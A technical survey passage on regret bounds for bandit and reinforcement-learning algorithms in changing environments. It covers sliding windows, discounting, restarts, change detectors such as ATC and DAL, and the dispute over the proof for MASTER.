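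The proof uses two environments with identical old data, in which arm 1 looks better than arm 2 by $T^{-\beta}$, for some β between 0 and 1/2. The old data are accurate in the first environment, but in the second, arm 2 has become slightly better than arm 1. UCB without any old data has regret of order $T^\beta\ln T$ in the first environment. A learner that uses the old data to reduce this regret by a factor of some power of T must try arm 2 less often. It then has too few new observations of arm 2 to detect the change in the second environment, where its regret is at least of order $T^{1-\beta}$. With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is about 31,600, compared with a regret of about 32 for UCB. The result holds even if the learner has the exact old means, so more old data do not help.

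If the learner knows a limit b on the bias, it can benefit safely. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two scores for each arm. One uses only new data. The other uses the pooled average of $n_0$ old and n new observations, with the smaller bonus that the larger sample allows, plus

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,b.$$

This extra term equals the stale share times the largest possible change, which is the largest bias a pooled average can have. The learner uses the lower of the two scores. Suppose it has 10,000 old observations and 100 new ones, the two averages agree, and the bonus is UCB's for a million rounds. The new data alone give a bonus of 0.53. With b = 0.01, pooling reduces it to about 0.06, so the learner uses the old data. With b = 0.6, pooling would raise it to 0.65, so the learner ignores them. With no limit on the bias, the extra term is infinite and the algorithm is ordinary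 UCB.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, study the same question for MDPs whose old data come from outdated transition probabilities. Because bandits are a special case of MDPs, the need for a known limit carries over. Let ν be that limit, on the distance between old and current transition probabilities. With unlimited old data, their lower bound for every learner is of order

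$$\min\left\{H\sqrt{SAK},\; H^2\nu K\right\}.$$

The second expression is linear in the number of episodes and in the size of the bias, and it appears in a lower bound that holds for every learner. It applies only until it reaches the first expression, which is the regret of learning from scratch. With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a million episodes, that happens at ν ≈ 0.0006. A learner that drops its old data can keep its regret to order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, apart from logarithms, however large the bias is.

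### One change need not cost more than $\sqrt T$

The lower bounds for every learner are far below the losses of the learners that pool. Known algorithms also come close to them. Garivier and Moulines cite a guarantee for EXP3.S, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues that keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms at random, mostly in proportion to their weights. Good rewards raise an arm's weight, and in every round each arm also receives a small equal share of the total. An arm that has paid badly for a long time therefore never falls so far behind that it cannot catch up. If the learner knows L in advance, the regret is at most

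$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{AT\,(L\ln(AT)+e)}.$$

For two arms, a million rounds and one change, this guarantee is between 15,000 and 21,000, depending on whether L counts the changes or the stretches they separate. It holds in every environment with one change, including the one in which UCB's average regret is about 458,000. The guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, within a logarithmic factor of the least that any learner can achieve, so UCB's linear regret is due to the algorithm rather than to the difficulty of the environment.

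## Proofs about forgetting on a schedule: windows, discounts and restarts

In the lower-bound constructions, UCB stays on the wrong arm because its old observations keep their full weight. A learner can keep UCB's averages and bonuses but compute them from less data. It can use only the latest observations, give each observation less weight as it ages, or delete everything at fixed intervals and start again. The designer sets the schedule in advance, so the learner forgets old data whether or not the environment has changed.

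### Three ways to forget

Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB. In round t, the learner looks only at the last W rounds. Let $N_W(a)$ be the number of times it chose arm a in those rounds, and $\hat\mu_W(a)$ the average reward it received from them. It picks the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_W(a)+\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min(t,W)}{N_W(a)}},$$

where ξ is a constant above 1/2. The window covers W rounds in total, not W observations of each arm, so a learner that hasn't tried an arm for W rounds has no data on it. In the version that Mendelson and Tadmor analyse, such an arm has an infinite score and the learner tries it again. A window therefore removes stale data and also forces the learner to keep exploring.

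Discounted UCB, which Garivier and Moulines credit to Kocsis and Szepesvári, gives an observation from round s the weight $\gamma^{t-s}$ in round t, with γ slightly below 1. It replaces the ordinary average and count with weighted ones. Discounting needs less storage than a window because the learner keeps two running totals per arm and multiplies them by γ in each round, whereas a window requires a record of the last W actions and rewards.

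A restarting learner runs an ordinary algorithm for W rounds, deletes all its data and begins again. Besbes and colleagues obtained their upper bound on regret under a variation budget by restarting EXP3, a relative of EXP3.S, this way.

The next table shows what share of the data is stale for a quantity that the learner observes every round and that changes after 10,000 rounds. The window is 1,000 rounds long and γ is 0.999. Restarts happen every 1,000 rounds, with the most recent one 500 rounds before the change.

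| Rounds since the change | All data | Sliding window | Discounting | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 400 | 96% | 60% | 67% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

Over all later rounds, the bias adds up to about 350 times the size of the change with restarts, 500 times with the window and 1,000 times with discounting. The restarting learner has the smallest bias, but its estimates are noisier because it has very little data after each restart. The discounted average is less noisy than the window's, and with γ = 0.998 it would match the window in both noise and summed bias. The length of the memory therefore matters much more than whether the learner uses a window or a discount.

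### What a long memory costs and what a short one costs

Suppose the environment drifts with total variation V and the learner uses a window of W rounds. As in the proof by Domingues and colleagues, each change affects the estimates for W rounds, so together the changes add at most about 2WV to the regret.

A short memory is also expensive, because the learner has to relearn what it has deleted. In a fixed environment, regret over W rounds can be of order $\sqrt{AW}$. A run of T rounds contains T/W stretches of that length, so relearning costs about $T\sqrt{A/W}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bound on regret is

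$$WV + T\sqrt{\frac{A}{W}}.$$

The two terms are equal when

$$W = A^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{2/3},$$

and each is then $(AV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This is the rate of the lower bound that Besbes and colleagues proved for every learner, and the window is as long as the stretches in the argument for that bound. Cheung and colleagues use the same window for the one-state case of their 2020 learner.

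For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the formula gives the following costs.

| Window W | Stale data, WV | Short memory, $T\sqrt{A/W}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44,700 | 45,700 |
| 12,600 | 12,600 | 12,600 | 25,200 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 104,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | more than T |

A window that is too long adds more regret than one that is too short by the same factor. Making it k times longer than the best length multiplies the regret from stale data by k, while making it k times shorter multiplies the regret from relearning by only $\sqrt k$. When V is uncertain, it is therefore safer to choose a shorter window.

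If the environment changes in L jumps, each jump adds at most W to the regret. Replacing WV with LW in the regret bound gives a best window of order $(T/L)^{2/3}$ and regret of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring the dependence on A.

### A better rate when the gap is fixed

Garivier and Moulines prove a lower rate for L jumps by treating the gaps between the arms as constants. With a fixed gap g, the learner needs only about $\ln W/g^2$ tries to rule out an inferior arm, and it repeats them about T/W times. Their theorem bounds the expected number of rounds in which the learner chooses a particular arm while that arm is inferior by

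$$C\,\frac{T\ln W}{W} + LW + \ln^2 W,$$

where C is about $4\xi/g^2$ plus a small constant, for rewards between 0 and 1, and g is the smallest gap the arm ever has while it is inferior. A window of $2\sqrt{T\ln T/L}$ rounds makes this of order $\sqrt{LT\ln T}$.

For one change and a million rounds, that window is about 7,400 rounds long. With ξ = 1 and g = 0.3, the theorem's upper bound is about 63,000 wrong choices. With g = 0.05 the bound is 1.9 million, more than the number of rounds, so the better rate gives no useful guarantee for arms this close together.

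The bound for discounting is of order $\sqrt{LT}\ln T$, with $\gamma = 1-\tfrac14\sqrt{L/T}$. Discounting never removes old data completely, so the proof allows a waiting period after each change, until the remaining bias is less than half the bonus. The other half covers the noise, which is why the discounted bonus is twice as large as the window's. For two arms, one change and a million rounds, γ is 0.99975 and, with ξ = 1, the waiting period is about 35,000 rounds.

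If changes occur at a constant rate of r per round, the window should not grow with T. Garivier and Moulines set $W = 2\sqrt{\ln(1/r)/r}$, which is about 166 rounds for one change per 1,000 rounds. With a constant rate of change, their regret bound is linear in T.

### The price of not knowing how much will change

The best window depends on V, which the learner can't know in advance because it includes future changes. If a designer sets the window as if V were 1, the regret bound contains the factor V + 1 instead of $V^{1/3}$, according to *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018). Ignoring other factors, the bound for a million rounds and V = 100 is then above a million, compared with 46,000 for a learner that knows V.

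Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, tune the window during the run. Their bandit-over-bandit method cuts the run into blocks and treats each candidate window length as an arm of a second bandit problem. At the start of a block, EXP3 picks a length. Sliding-window UCB then restarts with that length and runs until the block ends, and the block's total reward becomes EXP3's reward for its choice. EXP3 suits this task because the best window may differ from block to block, and EXP3's guarantee holds even if an adversary sets the rewards.

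The tuning has a price, which follows from the length M of the blocks. EXP3 makes T/M choices, each worth up to M, so it can lose about $M\sqrt{T/M} = \sqrt{TM}$ compared with the best fixed window length. But no window can be longer than its block, so the learner also pays at least about $T/\sqrt M$ for its short memory. The two costs are equal at $M = \sqrt T$, where each is $T^{3/4}$. The total bound is of order

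$$V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}.$$

For a million rounds, the blocks are 1,000 rounds long and the extra term is about 31,600. With V = 1, not knowing V raises the bound from 10,000 to about 41,600. The extra term is the smaller part of the bound once V exceeds $T^{1/4}$, about 32 here.

*Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) extends the method to discounting, with discount factors as the arms of the second bandit. In a generalised linear bandit, the mean reward, such as the probability of a click, is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of features. Its algorithm achieves the best possible rate without knowing V only if V is at least $d^{-1/2}T^{1/4}$. For learners that fit shared weights, all these $T^{2/3}$ rates depend on an assumption such as orthogonal actions, because of the gap in the early least-squares proofs. Algorithms that test for change can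 avoid the extra term when they keep a separate average for each arm.

### No window reaches the best rate for one change

Since $WV + T\sqrt{A/W}$ is only an upper bound, a well-chosen window might do better than $T^{2/3}$. If there is only one change, EXP3.S shows that regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ is possible. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB cannot match it. For every window of between A and T rounds, there is an environment with at most one change in which the learner's expected regret is at least

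$$\frac1{20}\min\left\{T,\;(A\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}.$$

The proof uses one environment against short windows and another against long ones. It sets ξ = 2 in the algorithm, and all rewards are deterministic.

**Short windows.** Suppose the environment never changes, one arm always gives a small reward g, and the others always give 0. With two arms, g = 0.064 and a window of W = 10,000 tries, both arms score 0.111 when the window contains 1,500 tries of the worse arm and 8,500 of the better one. The worse arm's score is all bonus, while the better arm's is 0.064 plus a bonus of 0.047.

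The learner picks the worse arm whenever that arm has fewer than 1,500 tries in the window, because its score is then higher. It therefore picks the better arm only while wrong choices make up at least 15% of the window. Those choices leave the window as they age, so the learner has to keep making new ones.

A counting argument turns this into a lower bound on regret. Each wrong choice can appear in the windows of at most W later rounds, and every correct choice after round W requires at least 0.15W wrong choices in its window. The number of wrong choices in the whole run is therefore at least 3/23 of T − W, or about 13%. In the example, the learner loses at least 8,300. For other window lengths, the proof sets g at order $\sqrt{A\ln W/W}$, which gives a loss of order $T\sqrt{A\ln W/W}$.

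**Long windows.** The other environment uses the lock-in that makes ordinary UCB fail, with W in place of T in the formula for q, the reward of the wrong arms. If the learner picks a wrong arm at the tie, that arm's score stays highest only until the old zeros start to leave the window. With W = 10,000 and 500 old tries of each arm, q is 0.19. The learner has a one-half chance of picking the wrong arm at the tie, and it then loses 0.81 per round for about 9,000 rounds, so its expected loss is about 3,600. This loss grows roughly in proportion to W.

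A longer window reduces the loss in the fixed environment but increases the loss from the lock-in. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rate $(A\ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

For two arms and a million rounds, the theorem's minimum is about 1,500, while EXP3.S's rate, $\sqrt{AT\ln(AT)}$, is about 5,400 with its constant set to 1, so the theorem does not separate the two algorithms at this horizon. The minimum exceeds $\sqrt{AT\ln(AT)}$ only after about three billion rounds, and exceeds the proven guarantee for EXP3.S, with its constants included, only after more than a trillion.

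The constant 1/20 is small partly because it has to hold for every number of arms and every window. Applying the two constructions directly to two arms and a million rounds gives a larger minimum regret. A window of 17,000 rounds has regret of at least about 6,500 in either environment, and any other length has a higher minimum in one of them. That is more than 5,400 but well below the 15,000 upper bound proved for EXP3.S, so the proofs don't show that EXP3.S beats a well-chosen window at a million rounds.

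The result is compatible with the $\sqrt{LT\ln T}$ rate that Garivier and Moulines prove, because their bound holds for a fixed gap and grows as the gap shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap after seeing T and W. For the 7,400-round window from the earlier formula, they can choose a gap of 0.073, which makes the learner lose at least 9,500.

A window costs reward even when the gap is large and nothing ever changes. Mendelson and Tadmor show that with a fixed gap g that is not too small, regret is at least

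$$\frac{(A-1)\,(T-W)\ln W}{3gW}.$$

For two arms, g = 0.3 and the same 7,400-round window, this is about 1,300. Ordinary UCB would try the worse arm about 300 times over the whole run and incur a regret of about 90.

### When a window mixes two environments

Windows can also mix old and new transition probabilities into an environment unlike either. Ortner and colleagues give an example with two states, which can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a green button. In the first environment, the green button does nothing. The red button always takes the learner from the right room to the left one, but takes it from left to right only with probability 1/D. In the second environment, the buttons swap roles. Both environments have diameter D, because a learner that knows which button works needs D presses on average to get from left to right.

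Suppose that all of a learner's observations of the red button come from the second environment and all those of the green button from the first. In these observations, neither button ever moves the learner. The estimated environment therefore has no path from one room to the other, so its diameter is infinite even if D is 1. This is why $\hat D$, which replaces D in the bound for learners that ignore change, can be infinite.

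In this example, Ortner and colleagues can choose the dates of the observations. Cheung and colleagues (2020) show that a sequence of moves within one window can produce nearly the same record. In their version, the working button always works, so a learner that knows which button it is can cross in one step. For example, a window might cover 1,000 rounds, with the buttons swapping roles every 250 rounds.

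| Rounds | Room | Button the learner presses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–251 | Left | Red | Nothing until round 251, when the learner crosses |
| 252–500 | Right | Green | Nothing |
| 501–751 | Right | Red | Nothing until round 751, when the learner crosses |
| 752–1,000 | Left | Green | Nothing |

In each room, the red button has worked once in 251 tries and the green button never. The learner therefore estimates that crossing takes 251 steps on average, when it actually takes one. For a window of W rounds, the estimate is about W/4, although the total variation is only 6 for any W.

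The error matters because the usual proof for UCRL bounds the span of the bias function in the learner's model by D, and here the model's diameter no longer gives that bound. Optimism helps only partly, because every model inside the ordinary confidence intervals has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\ln W}$, as Cheung and colleagues prove. Ignoring constants, this is about 33 for W = 10,000.

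This result concerns the model's diameter. It shows that the standard proof fails for a naive window, but not that the learner's regret is large.

Gajane and colleagues avoid the problem because they count jumps. Outside the steps that their term 2LW covers, the window contains a single environment. The full bound is

$$2LW + 66.12\left\lceil\frac{T}{\sqrt W}\right\rceil DS\sqrt{A\ln\frac T\delta},$$

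and the best window makes it of order $L^{1/3}(DST)^{2/3}A^{1/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With two states, two actions, D = 10, δ = 0.05 and one change, it falls below T only after about 1.1 billion steps. Under steady drift, every window is a mixture and this method of proof gives nothing useful.

### Widening the confidence intervals

Cheung and colleagues repair the proof by making the learner more optimistic. They add a constant η, measured in L1 distance, to the usual allowance for noise in the transition probabilities. In the example with the buttons, this lets the learner raise its estimate of the crossing probability by up to η/2. Crossing in the most favourable model then takes at most about 2/η steps, however long the window is.

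The general proof has two cases, depending on whether the widened set contains the true transition probabilities when the learner computes a new policy. If it does, the set contains an environment of diameter at most D, so the usual argument applies again. The extra optimism then adds regret of at most order Dη per step, or DηT over the run. If it does not, the transition probabilities must have changed by more than η within the recent window. Since their total variation is V_p, this can happen only about V_p/η times. Each occurrence affects about W steps, so together they add regret of order V_pW/η.

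Leaving out D, S and A, and writing V for the total variation, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{VW}{\eta} + \eta T + \frac{T}{\sqrt W}.$$

The first two terms are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{VW/T}$, and each is then $\sqrt{VWT}$. Making them equal to the third gives a window of $\sqrt{T/V}$ and regret of $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The full bound is of order

$$D\,(V_r+V_p+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

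up to logarithmic factors. In most bandit problems a narrower confidence interval leads to a better guarantee, so it is unusual that a wider one helps here.

This learner needs V_r and V_p to set W and η. Cheung and colleagues tune W and η during the run with the same two-level method they use for bandits. They replace EXP3 with a version for adversaries that react to the learner, because the state at the start of each block depends on the learner's earlier actions. The order of the bound doesn't change, since the $T^{3/4}$ regret added by tuning is no larger than the regret the learner already has.

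Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary confidence intervals are enough, without the widening, if for every pair of states some action leads directly from one to the other with at least a fixed probability throughout the run. An average of probabilities that are all at least 0.1 is itself at least 0.1, so averaging old and new data cannot make the move look impossible. The button example violates this condition because the working button keeps changing. The paper's example of an environment that satisfies it is inventory control with a fixed cost per order, under a mild condition on demand. A shop that fills its shelves in the morning can then end the day at any lower stock level with at least a fixed probability, whatever the season.

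### Restarting UCRL

Ortner and colleagues use restarts and keep the exponent of 2/3. Their learner is the modified UCRL whose set of plausible environments already allows for a known amount of change. It runs in phases and deletes all its data at the end of each, with phase i lasting

$$\left\lceil\frac{i^2}{(V_r+V_p)^2}\right\rceil$$

steps. For V_r + V_p = 1, the phases last 1, 4, 9 and 16 steps and so on. In a million steps the learner reaches phase 144, which would last 20,736 steps. After t steps, a phase lasts about $2(t/V)^{2/3}$ steps, where V = V_r + V_p. This is the order of the best memory for a run of length t, so the schedule doesn't require the learner to know T.

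Applying the bound for the modified UCRL to each phase and adding up gives regret of at most

$$74\,(V_r+V_p)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,DS\sqrt{A\ln\frac{16S^2AT^5}{\delta}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The exponents of V and T are the best possible. The constants are so large that, with two states, two actions, D = 10, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the bound falls below T only after about 19 trillion steps.

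Ortner and colleagues compare their schedule with an earlier one by Jaksch and co-authors, which sets the restarts by the number of changes L. The earlier bound has the same form, with L + 1 in place of V. The two bounds are of the same order when there are a few large changes. Under gradual drift, the earlier bound becomes useless once L reaches order $T^{1/3}$, or about 100 changes in a million steps.

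The theorem of Ortner and colleagues requires knowing more than the total variation, because the learner must widen its confidence intervals in each phase by the amount of change in that phase. A designer who knows only that a bridge's on-time probability will fall by 0.6 at some point can set the schedule, but won't know which phase's intervals to widen. Using 0.6 as an upper limit for every phase is safe, but the regret bound grows with the sum of these limits, which is 86.4 over 144 phases.

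The learner can also leave out the widening. Ortner and colleagues prove that a bound of the same form then holds with $\hat D$ in place of D, but $\hat D$ is infinite in the example with the buttons. The widened window of Cheung and colleagues needs only the two totals, but its bound grows with $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. In episodic Q-learning, the learner doesn't need to know about each phase if the allowance for change is the same for every state and action, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which action has the highest one.

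Even then, the schedule depends on the total variation. Ortner and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms can reach the variation-based rates without knowing the total variation. They expect the same to be difficult in MDPs, because to check whether an action has changed, a learner must first reach the state where that action is available, and it may lose reward on the way.

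## Proofs and tests of detecting a change before discarding data

A learner that forgets on a schedule throws away good data whenever nothing has changed. A learner can instead keep all its data until they show signs of a change, then start again. To test a stream of observations of one quantity, a detector compares the average before and after each point where the change could have happened, and raises an alarm if any of these differences is too large to be noise.

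How large is too large depends on the number of observations on each side. With a observations before the split, b after it and noise of standard deviation σ, chance alone makes the two averages differ by about $\sigma\sqrt{1/a+1/b}$. Dividing the observed difference by this amount and squaring the result gives a measure of the evidence for a change,

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\cdot\frac{(\text{difference between the averages})^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

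Suppose the mean changes by σ after 100 observations. Ignoring noise, the evidence for a change is 9 after ten new observations and 50 after a hundred, and it never exceeds 100, however many more arrive.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and it makes the learner discard valid data. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm, during which the estimate stays biased. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

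### The shortest possible delay

The best achievable delay depends on how much one new observation reveals about the change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. For a turn that can lead to several next states, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{s'} p_{new}(s')\ln\frac{p_{new}(s')}{p_{old}(s')}.$$

Alami and colleagues prove that if a detector's probability of a false alarm is at most δ, its expected delay is at least of order

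$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The result applies when δ is small and there is plentiful data from before the change. For example, a turn might lead to the bridge with probability 0.8 and to a diversion with probability 0.2. If the two probabilities swap, KL is 0.83, and with δ = 0.001 the formula gives a delay of about 8 visits to the turn. If the probability of reaching the bridge only falls from 0.8 to 0.7, KL is 0.028 and the delay is about 245 visits.

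Their own detector starts a new forecaster at every observation. Each forecaster predicts the next observation from the frequencies observed since it started. The detector raises an alarm when a later forecaster has predicted sufficiently better than the one that started at the last restart.

They state that its delay is of the same order as the lower bound, but the argument has a gap. It first shows that the delay is of order ln(1/δ) divided by the sum of the squared changes in probability. It then replaces that sum with KL by citing Pinsker's inequality, which gives a lower bound on KL, but this step needs an upper bound. The claim still holds if every next state had a reasonable probability before the change. But if a probability rises from 0.001 to 0.101, the upper bound on the delay is about 37 times the lower bound.

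### How a missed change hides the next one

Many proofs about detection assume that every change is large enough, and far enough from the next, for the detector to find it. Gafni and colleagues drop this assumption in their paper on multiple change points. The detector will then miss some changes, and the data from before them will contaminate the average it uses to look for the next change.

Suppose a quantity has mean 0 for n observations, 1 for the next n, and then 0 again. If the detector misses the first change, its average for the period before the second one is 0.5, so the visible gap is 0.5 instead of 1. After b observations of the third stretch, with σ = 1, the evidence is

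$$\frac{2nb}{2n+b}\cdot\frac14 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{nb}{n+b}.$$

For the first few new observations, the evidence is about a quarter of what a detector with clean data would have. With n = 50, it is 2.3 instead of 8.3 after ten new observations, and 8.3 instead of 25 after fifty.

In this example, the lost evidence is always less than n/2, the evidence for the first change when the second one happens. The detector had raised no alarm by then, so apart from noise that evidence was below the threshold. A missed change can therefore hide at most about one threshold's worth of evidence. Gafni and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart.

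### A detector that ignores small changes

Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), predicts each value by the average since its last restart. It restarts when the evidence at any split reaches

$$6\ln n + 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_r} + 2\ln\frac{\pi^2}{3}, \qquad \alpha_r = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2r^2},$$

where r is the round of the last restart, n the number of observations since then, and α a limit on the expected number of false alarms in the whole run. The algorithm needs to know σ but not T or L. With α = 0.05 and no restart so far, the threshold is 37 after 100 observations and 92 after a million. After an alarm, ATC keeps only the latest observation.

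ATC usually never reacts to a change of σ/2 that comes after 100 observations, because the evidence cannot exceed 25. Ignoring such a change adds little loss. Under squared error, the bias from a change of size $c$ after $a$ observations adds about $c^2ab/(a+b)$ to a learner's total loss over the next $b$ observations, which is exactly σ² times the evidence. The threshold therefore limits the loss as well as the evidence, whether ATC finds a large change quickly or never finds a small one.

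Each change thus adds loss of order $\sigma^2\ln T$. Noise adds a similar amount in every stretch, since an average of n observations has a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$ and these errors sum to about $\sigma^2\ln n$. Gafni and colleagues prove that ATC's regret is at most of order

$$\sigma^2(L+1)\ln T + M^2L,$$

where M is the largest difference between any two means. They also prove that every learner has a worst-case regret of at least order

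$$\sigma^2(L+1)\ln\frac{T}{L+1},$$

provided that M is not too small compared with σ. For a million rounds and 9 changes, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 11.5. With 999 changes they are 13.8 and 6.9. The authors conjecture that a learner that knows T and L could close the gap.

Regret this low is possible only because the loss is squared error. For absolute error, the reported lower bound is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, the same growth rate as in bandits.

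### The tests of ATC

In simulations with five changes, ATC's average regret over 5,000 runs grew in proportion to ln T, as the theorem predicts. One stretch lasted only ten observations. In the run the paper shows, ATC missed two changes in a row but detected a later one.

Another simulation had a single change of 0.75σ after 50 observations. A detector with a fixed threshold of about 23 on the same scale did better than ATC at first, as the formula suggests, because the evidence for that change cannot exceed 28 and ATC's threshold is already 37 by round 100. Over longer runs, the fixed threshold caused more and more false alarms, and ATC overtook it.

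The test on real data uses one series of processor-use measurements from Amazon Web Services. The authors marked four change-points by hand and took the average of each stretch as its true mean. ATC had a lower cumulative regret than a 30-observation window or a discount factor of 0.98, both tuned on other data. The longest stretch has 2,983 observations. If the noise were independent, that stretch would add about 99σ² to the window's regret and about 9σ² to a running average's, so ATC benefits from long periods without a change.

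The hand-marked stretches also fit ATC's model of sudden jumps, and one series isn't enough to tell how often the result would hold. ATC followed the series with σ = 1 or 4, but with σ = 0.5 it raised so many false alarms that its regret kept climbing.

### Changes that the learner does not see

ATC observes the quantity in every round, but a bandit learner observes only the arm it chooses, and a learner in an MDP observes only the states it reaches. No test can therefore detect an improvement in an arm or state the learner has abandoned unless the learner keeps returning to it (forced exploration).

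Suppose a learner spends a fraction f of its rounds trying all A arms in turn, and its detector needs m new observations of the changed arm. The exploration costs at most fT, and each change goes unnoticed for about mA/f rounds. If every such round costs at most 1, the total for L changes is at most

$$fT + \frac{LmA}{f},$$

which is smallest, at $2\sqrt{LmAT}$, when $f=\sqrt{LmA/T}$. For two arms, one change, m = 20 and a million rounds, the learner explores in 0.6% of rounds and loses at most about 12,600. Half of that is the cost of exploration, which it pays even if nothing changes. Since m grows only like ln T, the total is of order $\sqrt{LAT}$ up to a logarithmic factor, so detection can reach the best rate for L jumps.

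In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) present DAL, a general method that runs any bandit algorithm designed for fixed environments, explores a small set of actions on a schedule, and restarts the algorithm when a detector raises an alarm. In a linear bandit, d well-chosen actions are enough, because any change in the weights changes the reward of at least one of them. If the algorithm's regret in a fixed environment is of order $C\sqrt T$, DAL's is of order $C\sqrt{(L+1)T}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided the changes are large enough and far enough apart.

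The theorem's exploration schedule is very sparse. For the linear experiments, with 50,000 rounds and ten exploratory actions, the formula gives one exploration cycle in about 165,000 rounds until the first alarm (if log² T means the square of the natural logarithm), which is longer than the run. In experiments with a finite set of actions, however, the detectors also used the bandit algorithm's own observations, and these must have triggered most of the early alarms. DAL had lower regret than its competitors in these tests.

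At the slowest drift, WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true amount of variation, had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one model and 3.4 times in another. At faster drift, it had lower regret than DAL in two of the three models.

In an MDP, reaching the state that needs checking can take a very long time. If only one sequence of nine turns leads to a junction, with four choices at each turn, a driver choosing at random gets there about once in 262,000 episodes. A learner that remembers the route gets there more often, unless a change has blocked the route too.

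### One detector for every state and action

Alami and colleagues combine their detector with UCRL. They attach one detector to each state-action pair to monitor where it leads, and an alarm from any of them deletes the data for all pairs. Their regret bound is of order

$$DS\sqrt{ALT\ln\frac T\delta}+\frac{L\ln(L/\delta)}{\min \mathrm{KL}},$$

where the minimum is over the changes. The first term is roughly the bound for UCRL if it restarted exactly at each change, and the second is the detection delay.

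A detector receives an observation only when the learner visits its pair, but the second term counts the delay as though every step gave another observation of the pair that changed. The algorithm has no forced exploration, so the delay can be far longer than the bound allows for a pair the learner rarely visits. The detectors also monitor only the next states, so a change in rewards alone never triggers an alarm. In simulations on synthetic MDPs, the algorithm collected almost as much reward as a UCRL learner that was given the time of every change.

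### MASTER and its tests

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, an algorithm designed to work without knowing how often or how much the environment will change. It runs an ordinary optimistic learner, such as UCB, and uses the learner's forecast of the best achievable reward. In a fixed environment the forecast is almost never too low, and the average reward soon comes close to it.

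MASTER uses two tests to detect changes. One checks whether rewards have fallen well below the forecast, as they do when a favoured action gets worse. If a neglected action gets better, nothing the learner observes contradicts the forecast, so MASTER also starts fresh copies of the learner at random times, with no earlier data. A copy that starts after the improvement can discover it, and the other test checks whether a copy has earned more than the forecast allowed. If either test raises an alarm, MASTER restarts from scratch.

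The copies vary in length because smaller improvements take longer to detect. In a block of about a million rounds, MASTER starts an average of 32 copies of 1,024 rounds each, which take up about 3% of the block. While a short copy runs, it makes the decisions and the longer ones pause.

Wei and Luo state that the regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\right\}$$

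for bandits and episodic MDPs, ignoring logarithms and other factors. For average-reward MDPs, MASTER must know the largest diameter, or else both L and V.

### The dispute over MASTER

The tests contain large constants. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate how many rounds, T, are needed before the tests can raise an alarm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that the tests examine can't exceed 1. For a million rounds, the thresholds are at least 15.6 for the test that looks for improvements and 5.2 for the other test. By the paper's theorem, the thresholds are within reach only when T is at least 1.24 billion, but that figure applies to the first test. By the paper's lemma, the second could raise an alarm from about 80 million rounds.

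The paper also shows that MASTER's regret bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ is about $4\times10^{14}$. In its simulations of five-armed bandits with 100,000 rounds, MASTER raised no alarm in any setting over 4,000 runs. It performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random in 5% of rounds.

Methods with ordinary detectors did better. With ten evenly spaced changes that moved the means by 0.1 to 0.4, one such method declared 8.3 changes on average. In a harder problem, where each new best arm led by at most 0.05, it declared 1.2. Versions without forced exploration had even lower regret, which suggests UCB's own exploration was enough in these environments.

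The objection that the thresholds are too high to be useful does not make the theorem false, but a later objection challenges its proof. It appears in *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) and concerns the coin flips that decide where copies start. A block of rounds ends early if a test raises an alarm, and whether that happens depends on which copies have started. One step of the proof considers only rounds that the block has reached, yet it gives each coin its original probability and treats the coins as independent. *DARLING* argues that reaching a round gives information about the coins, that the regret bound is therefore invalid, and that an easy repair is unlikely. The DAL paper of October 2026 repeats the claim that the published proof fails. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

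The objection may have an answer. Whether a block reaches round t depends on the rewards and coins of earlier rounds, which a copy starting in round t cannot have affected. The coin that decides whether the copy starts therefore keeps its original probability given everything that happened before, which is all that a proof counting the coins in order needs. The disputed step also uses the forecast in round t, which a new copy would change, but this seems to matter for at most one round in each stretch without change. Until someone writes out such a repair in full, it is safer to treat the bound as unproved.

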